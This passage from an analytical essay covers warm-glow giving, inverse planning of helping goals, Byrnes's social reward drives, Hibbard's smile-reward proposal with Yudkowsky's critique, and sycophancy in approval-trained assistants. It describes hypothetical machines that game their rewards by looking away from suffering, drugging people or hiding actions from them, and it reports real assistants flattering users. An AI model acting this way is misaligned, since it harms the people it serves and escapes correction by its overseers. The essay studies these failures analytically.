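Bishop replies that the critics have confused hypothetical giving with actual giving. Someone who answers a hypothetical question can enjoy feeling generous without paying anything, and an analyst should not treat that enjoyment as willingness to pay. But a person who gives up money for the satisfaction of giving values that satisfaction, just as a person who buys a concert ticket values the music. Bishop therefore separates what a donor would pay to see the good done by anybody from what she would pay to give even if someone else then gave less by the same amount. The second sum is what she would pay for warm glow alone, and he would include both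 in the measure of welfare.

This seems right for a single donor, but less so when there are many. Suppose the council can use taxes to give Ben food worth 15 to him. Or it can leave him to a street collection, in which 100 neighbours pay the same total but a third of the money goes on running it, so he gets food worth 10. If each neighbour gets a glow worth 0.1, the collection scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the taxes score 15. Counting the glow therefore means that Ben should eat less so that his neighbours can feel generous. The neighbours would probably be ashamed of that result, since people who enjoy helping usually want the person they help to be better off.

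One could make the same complaint about other small pleasures that together outweigh one person's need, so it may be an objection to adding up welfare rather than to warm glow. A problem more specific to warm glow is that giving doesn't show whether the giver has gained. Suppose a collector stops Ana in the street, and a donation would cost her 2. If giving brings her a glow worth 3, she gives and is 1 better off. If instead refusing would make her feel guilt as bad as losing 3, she also gives, but she is 2 worse off than if she had taken another route. Her donation is the same in both cases, so an analyst who sees only the donation can't tell whether to add 1 or subtract 2.

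Other people give because they think they ought to. Bergstrom mentions a follow-up survey of people who had said they would pay to restore wild animal populations. About 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing the animals would survive, or of having contributed to a good cause. Someone who pays her share out of duty may be no happier for it, as in Sen's account of commitment, in which case there is no warm glow to include in a measure of her welfare.

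It would help to know whether people seek out chances to give when nobody has asked them. The shoppers who used another supermarket door to avoid the Salvation Army collector apparently did not expect to enjoy giving, so the donations she collected are poor evidence of how much pleasure she brought shoppers. A man who crosses the road to give her money probably does enjoy it, and there is no good reason to count that enjoyment differently from his enjoyment of lunch.

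## Inferring social wants from behaviour and building them into machines

Ana may know why she gave Ben flowers, but anyone else has to infer it from what she did. That includes an economist trying to count her wants and an engineer building a machine to serve them. Computer scientists have a method for making such guesses, and it shows which of Ana's choices are worth observing.

### Reading goals from actions

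The method assumes that people choose fairly sensible ways to get what they want. An observer considers each goal Ana might have, estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to do what she did, and favours the goals that make her action likely. Researchers call this inverse planning because it works from an action back to a goal, the reverse of planning.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), used inverse planning to explain how people recognise helping and hindering. Their model has two agents, Large and Small. Small wants to reach an object. Large may want an object too, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward is

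R_Large = ρ × E(R_Small) − c.

Here E(R_Small) is the reward Large expects Small to get, c is the cost of Large's own action, and ρ is how much Large cares about Small. Large helps Small if ρ is positive and hinders Small if it is negative. ρ plays the same role as the weight Ana puts on Ben's payoff, and it likewise doesn't specify why the helper cares.

The definition doesn't depend on any particular movement. Large can help by pushing Small towards a flower, by moving a boulder or just by getting out of the way, so an observer who looked only for pushing would miss the other two.

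To test the model, the researchers showed twenty adults short animations of Large and Small in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. They stopped each of 24 scenes at four points and asked after each of the 96 clips what Large wanted. In one scene Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so at first it could want either. Then it blocks Small's path, and hindering becomes the better explanation.

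People's answers correlated at 0.83 with the inverse planning model's predictions and at 0.77 with those of a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The overall difference is small, but the rival had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it directly to people's answers. The inverse planning model did well on the social goals in particular, with correlations of 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

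These judgements may not require much experience. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used a similar model in experiments with ten-month-olds and argued that infants already judge others by the mental states behind their actions.

### What a gift reveals

Suppose it is Ben's birthday, and an observer thinks Ana wants either to see him smile or to give him something he will be satisfied with for a long time. The observer starts with even odds. After seeing which present she chooses, he should multiply the odds by

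P(choice if she wants the smile) / P(choice if she wants his satisfaction).

If one present would both draw the biggest smile and satisfy Ben longest, either kind of giver would probably choose it. If each would do so 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay even. The observer could watch Ana give a hundred presents like this and learn nothing about which of the two she wants.

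Now suppose the presents differ, as the bouquet and the bonsai did in the studies of smile-seeking. A giver who wants the smile picks the showier present 90% of the time, and one who wants Ben's satisfaction picks it 10% of the time. If Ana picks the showier one, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds that she wants the smile become nine to one, a probability of 90%. A second choice like this would raise the odds to 81 to one, or about 99%.

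Nobody is perfectly consistent, so the model of Ullman and colleagues allows for mistakes. The probability that an agent chooses an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how well the action serves the agent's goal and β is how reliably the agent chooses better actions. They set β to 2. If the showier of two presents is worth about 1.1 more to a giver who wants the smile, she picks it 90% of the time, because the odds are e^(2 × 1.1), or about 9 to 1. With a difference of only 0.2, she would pick it about 60% of the time, and her choice would be much weaker evidence of what she wants.

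The calculation also assumes that Ana knows what Ben likes. The model's agents likewise have accurate beliefs about their world, which the researchers admit is a simplification. Real givers make mistakes, as many did about the gift cards in the smile-seeking studies. Suppose 80% of givers who want Ben's satisfaction wrongly believe that the showier present will satisfy him more. Givers who want his satisfaction would then pick the showier present 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Ana's choice would raise the probability that she wants the smile only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.74), or 55%. To learn much from her choice, the observer would also have to ask what she thought Ben would like.

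Ana may want both things to some degree. In that case the observer should estimate how much weight she gives to each, rather than decide which type of giver she is. Ullman and colleagues do something similar by considering values of ρ from 1 to 9. The most informative choices would again be those that show how much Ben would have to lose before she gave up the smile.

A third possibility is that Ana wants Ben to like her. This is harder to model, because her reward then depends on what he concludes about her:

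R_Ana = λ × E(Ben's estimate of ρ) − c,

where λ is how much she cares about his opinion. The concern for image in Bénabou and Tirole's formula works in a similar way. To decide whether the present was thoughtful, Ben has to consider what Ana believed he would like. The observer therefore has to think about Ana thinking about Ben thinking about what she thought. Ullman and colleagues leave out reasoning this deep. In their maze, Small treats other agents as moving more or less at random, so it can't form an opinion of a helper.

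The new hypothesis also needs its own evidence. Suppose all three wants are equally likely at first, and that someone who wants to be liked picks the showier present half the time. When Ana picks it, the probabilities become 60% that she wants the smile, 33% that she wants to be liked and 7% that she wants Ben's satisfaction. Then she puts it in a pile of presents without her name on it, and stays to watch him open it. Someone who wants the smile or Ben's satisfaction might do that half the time, but someone who wants to be liked would do it perhaps 5% of the time. The probability that she wants to be liked falls to about 5%, and the probability that she wants the smile rises to 86%.

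### Four social rewards

An engineer could also use a formula like Ullman's to build a helpful machine, by giving it a positive ρ. Steven Byrnes, whose interest in human drives comes partly from the problem of building safe AI, thinks caring about other people involves several rewards. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit deep in the brain produces four of them. Which one a person gets depends on whether her circuit treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about her.

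| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friend to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want my friend to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The table's rows correspond to positive and negative ρ. Its columns separate Ana's wish for Ben to recover from her wish for him to think well of her. Nobody has found the circuit, so the table is better evidence of the choices a designer might face than of how the brain works.

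Sympathy Reward may not be enough to make a machine kind. On Byrnes's account, it makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, and a person can end the unpleasantness without ending the suffering. She can look away, persuade herself that the sufferer is really fine, or come to see him as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things.

Suppose a machine looks after Ben at home and loses 10 points whenever it detects that he is in pain. Fetching his medicine would end the pain but lose the machine 4 points. It would lose none by turning its camera to the wall, so it does that instead.

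The designer could add Approval Reward. Suppose the machine gains 3 points if Ben is grateful and loses 8 if he later complains that it ignored him. Fetching the medicine now scores −4 + 3 = −1 and turning away scores −8, so the machine helps. But if Ben is too ill to notice what it does, he will neither thank it nor complain, and it will turn away again.

But the machine's score depends on what it detects. To make it care about Ben, a designer has to make it compare plans by how he will actually be, even when it will get no information about the result. Batson's participants who helped without expecting to learn the outcome seem to have been closer to this kind of caring.

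Byrnes acknowledges that people often attend to suffering friends, and he suggests several reasons. Anxiety can hold a person's attention against her will, and she may love the friend. She may also enjoy imagining how compassionate she looks. Byrnes also uses approval to explain why people tend to feel better than normal after helping, since sympathy alone should only bring them back to their normal mood once the suffering stops.

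The two rewards can also conflict. If Ben is miserable and refuses treatment, sympathy gives Ana some reason to slip an antidepressant into his soup, or to put him in an experience machine against his will. The prospect of his disapproval deters her, since he would be furious if he knew. Byrnes thinks approval usually outweighs sympathy in such cases. That may be true of people, who can feel ashamed just by imagining someone's disapproval. But a machine that responded only to actual complaints would not be deterred if it could make sure that Ben never found out.

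Ana may also have a more direct reason not to drug Ben, since he doesn't want her to. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a 2023 essay by Kaj Sotala, proposes that caring about someone involves wanting their preferences satisfied in the way they would like. Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but likes to think of a friend enjoying her collection. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know, so that he could stop telling her about them. A machine with this motive would have a reason to find out what Ben wanted, not just to make him cheerful. It would still have to decide when to overrule him, as people sometimes do with small children.

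### Does concern for others come free with learning?

Designers might not have to build in concern for others if it develops by itself in any sufficiently capable learner. Beren Millidge argues for something like this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). An animal can't experience every possible situation, so its brain has to estimate the reward from a new one by its resemblance to old ones. Ben burning his hand resembles Ana burning hers, and her brain probably uses much of the same machinery to represent both. Her estimate of how bad it would be to burn herself should therefore also affect how bad his burn seems to her. To prevent this completely, her brain would need separate concepts for everything that can happen to her and everything that can happen to others, which Millidge thinks would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience.

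His theory predicts that we feel more empathy for those who are more like us. He points out that people feel more for their own group than for outsiders, and more for species closely related to ours. The theory also predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals. Rats, for example, will refuse to press a lever for food if pressing it gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit the theory, but they would also fit an evolved concern for relatives and companions.

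Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would soon remove the spillover. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but one bite corrects the mistake. Similarly, if Ana's brain can tell her own burn from Ben's, it should learn that only her own hurts her.

He gives a numerical example. Suppose that being about to eat a cookie has a value of 10 to him, and that seeing Joe about to eat one has a value of 2, because the two situations are similar. When he eats his own cookie, he gets the reward of 10 he expected, so its value stays the same. When he sees Joe eat one, he expects 2 but gets 0, so the value of Joe's cookie falls. With the learning update used earlier for Ana's smiles and a learning rate of 0.1, that value would be about 0.7 after ten of Joe's cookies and about 0.2 after twenty. Eventually he wouldn't care whether Joe had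 a cookie.

In the comments on Millidge's essay, where Byrnes had raised the same objection about chocolate, another reader asked whether this isn't just what happens, since most adults who see a stranger eating chocolate don't seem to taste it themselves. Byrnes agreed that chocolate wasn't the best example, but said that he still winces when he sees someone get punched in the stomach. Millidge thought that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and agreed that the effect would probably disappear if training pushed a system hard enough in another direction. So he now seems to defend the weaker claim that spillover supplies raw material which evolution or an engineer can preserve and shape.

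One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that spillover might last without a special mechanism if others' welfare predicts one's own. A small child is more likely to eat well if her parents are healthy and content, so her concern for them would keep benefiting her. This is the provision view again. Byrnes answered that a concern learned this way should have ended once he could support himself, just as he stopped avoiding driving once he was old enough to drive.

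Byrnes therefore thinks the brain must have some way to prevent learning from removing concern for others. In *Social drives 1*, he gives the example of a spider. Evolution can build a brain that reacts with alarm to the sight of a spider, but it can't build in a detector for nearby spiders that are out of sight. If the alarm responded only to the sight, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Since they don't, he argues, the innate alarm must also respond to thoughts that resemble seeing a spider. Thinking about an absent friend's pain could set off an innate reaction in the same way. In the cookie example, Byrnes would then get a real reward of 2 when a friend ate a cookie, which would match his expectation and leave him nothing to unlearn.

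Sotala takes a position between the two. He thinks people have to simulate each other constantly to manage ordinary life. Two people carrying a table across a room, for example, often know without speaking who should take which end. Once a mind can simulate what others want, he argues, it needs only one more component, which makes it value others getting what they want. Byrnes answered that this component is the hard part, since one could equally say that a machine that understands the phrase "not killing everyone" needs only one more component to value it. Sotala replied that a wish to fulfil others' preferences probably has a simpler description than a specific rule like that, and might emerge in systems that companies train to predict and please people, though he didn't claim to know what training would produce it.

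Byrnes has the stronger argument about simple learners. If a system can tell its own rewards from other people's, and gets nothing when others do well, ordinary learning gives it no reason to keep caring about them. But he and Millidge both think that the overlap between self and other could contribute to human concern for others, so they disagree less than their essays' titles suggest. Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by training artificial agents that live together but get reward only for their own food, and measuring at intervals what they would give up to feed each other. If Byrnes is right, any early generosity should fade with experience.

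### Hibbard's smiling machines

A designer who can't rely on concern for others to develop by itself has to reward it, and needs some sign that people are doing well. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed using people's facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness from these signs, then build what those machines had learned into much more intelligent ones as their basic source of reward. Hibbard hoped that the more intelligent machines would feel "unconditional love for all humans".

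Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might find easier ways to obtain its reward. In an email that Hibbard answered in May 2003, Yudkowsky suggested that the machine could drug people into happiness or replace them with huge numbers of tiny mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

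Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face, which even simple programs can learn to do.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with putting them in the right category. Any machine can distinguish a smiley face from Ben's face, but its training may not settle whether it counts both as smiles. A difference from ordinary faces isn't enough to exclude something either. The smile of a man with severe burns may look unlike any in the training pictures, but it should still count.

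He supported this by counting the possible categories. With four pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the images, the other six can still be sorted in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so 64 categories fit all the labels. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels, and vastly more categories would fit any realistic set of labels. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises as well as on the examples.

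Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The program classified every test photograph correctly but failed in the field. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using a program like the army's.

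The number of possible categories doesn't show that a machine is likely to learn a strange one. People also learn what a smile is from limited examples, and agree about most new cases. Hibbard was right to expect that machines would get much better at recognising faces. But Yudkowsky has another objection, which applies even if the machine recognises human smiles perfectly. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

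This second objection is much stronger, because better recognition doesn't answer it. Ana would be horrified by a smile that a surgeon had forced on Ben. A machine rewarded for the smile itself would be responding to a cue, like the robin that attacks red feathers, but unlike the robin it could also produce the cue.

By 2008 Hibbard had proposed that machines should value people's long-term satisfaction with their lives. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that a machine could increase its reward by making people easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, but said that his admission had made it moot. People changed in this way would really be satisfied. If Ana lost her wish for Ben's company and was content with a photograph of the sea, a measure of satisfaction would record an improvement.

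### Assistants trained on approval

Companies train present AI assistants partly on human approval, though not by having them read people's faces for reward. In the usual method, people compare answers to the same question. A second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains the assistant to produce answers that this program scores highly. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues that this method mainly shapes an assistant's surface behaviour, and so could teach it to seem kind without being kind.

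The clearest warning came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that the update had added a reward based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-up is a cruder signal than a smile, but Hibbard's critics would have recognised the problem, since people often approve of answers that aren't good for them.

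Flattery from AI models can affect how users treat other people. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained its assistant only on such ratings would be training it to flatter.

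Making an assistant sound sympathetic doesn't solve the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to give warmer replies. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the users said they were sad. A good friend may be tempted to agree with someone who is upset, but will usually correct a mistake about medicine.

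None of this shows that an assistant wants approval. Its training used approval as a reward, but a learner can learn to do what was rewarded without having the reward as a goal. If an assistant praises Ana's bad poem, it may have something like a goal of pleasing her, or it may only have learned that praise usually follows poems. As with presents, an observer would need a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Researchers could tell the assistant that Ana hates praise and will give harsh criticism a better rating. If it then criticised the poem, that would suggest it was choosing its words to win her approval, though it might also just be following her wishes.

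Hewson suggests rewarding a model for the other person's reward instead of its own. This definition of kindness is close to Ullman's formula for helping. In his method, the model answers a message, then takes the other person's place in the conversation and writes their next reply. The trainer scores this second reply as if the person had written it, and trains the model on the score. He reports no experiments, and the method assumes that the other person wants what the model would want in the same position. To help Ana with an angry letter to her sister, for example, the model would have to infer whether Ana wants to win the quarrel or make up with her sister.

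Hewson also acknowledges that his method accounts for only one person's good, so it could lead a model to help that person harm somebody else. In the flattery experiments, the people on the other side of the quarrels never spoke to the machine, so they couldn't give it a thumbs-down.
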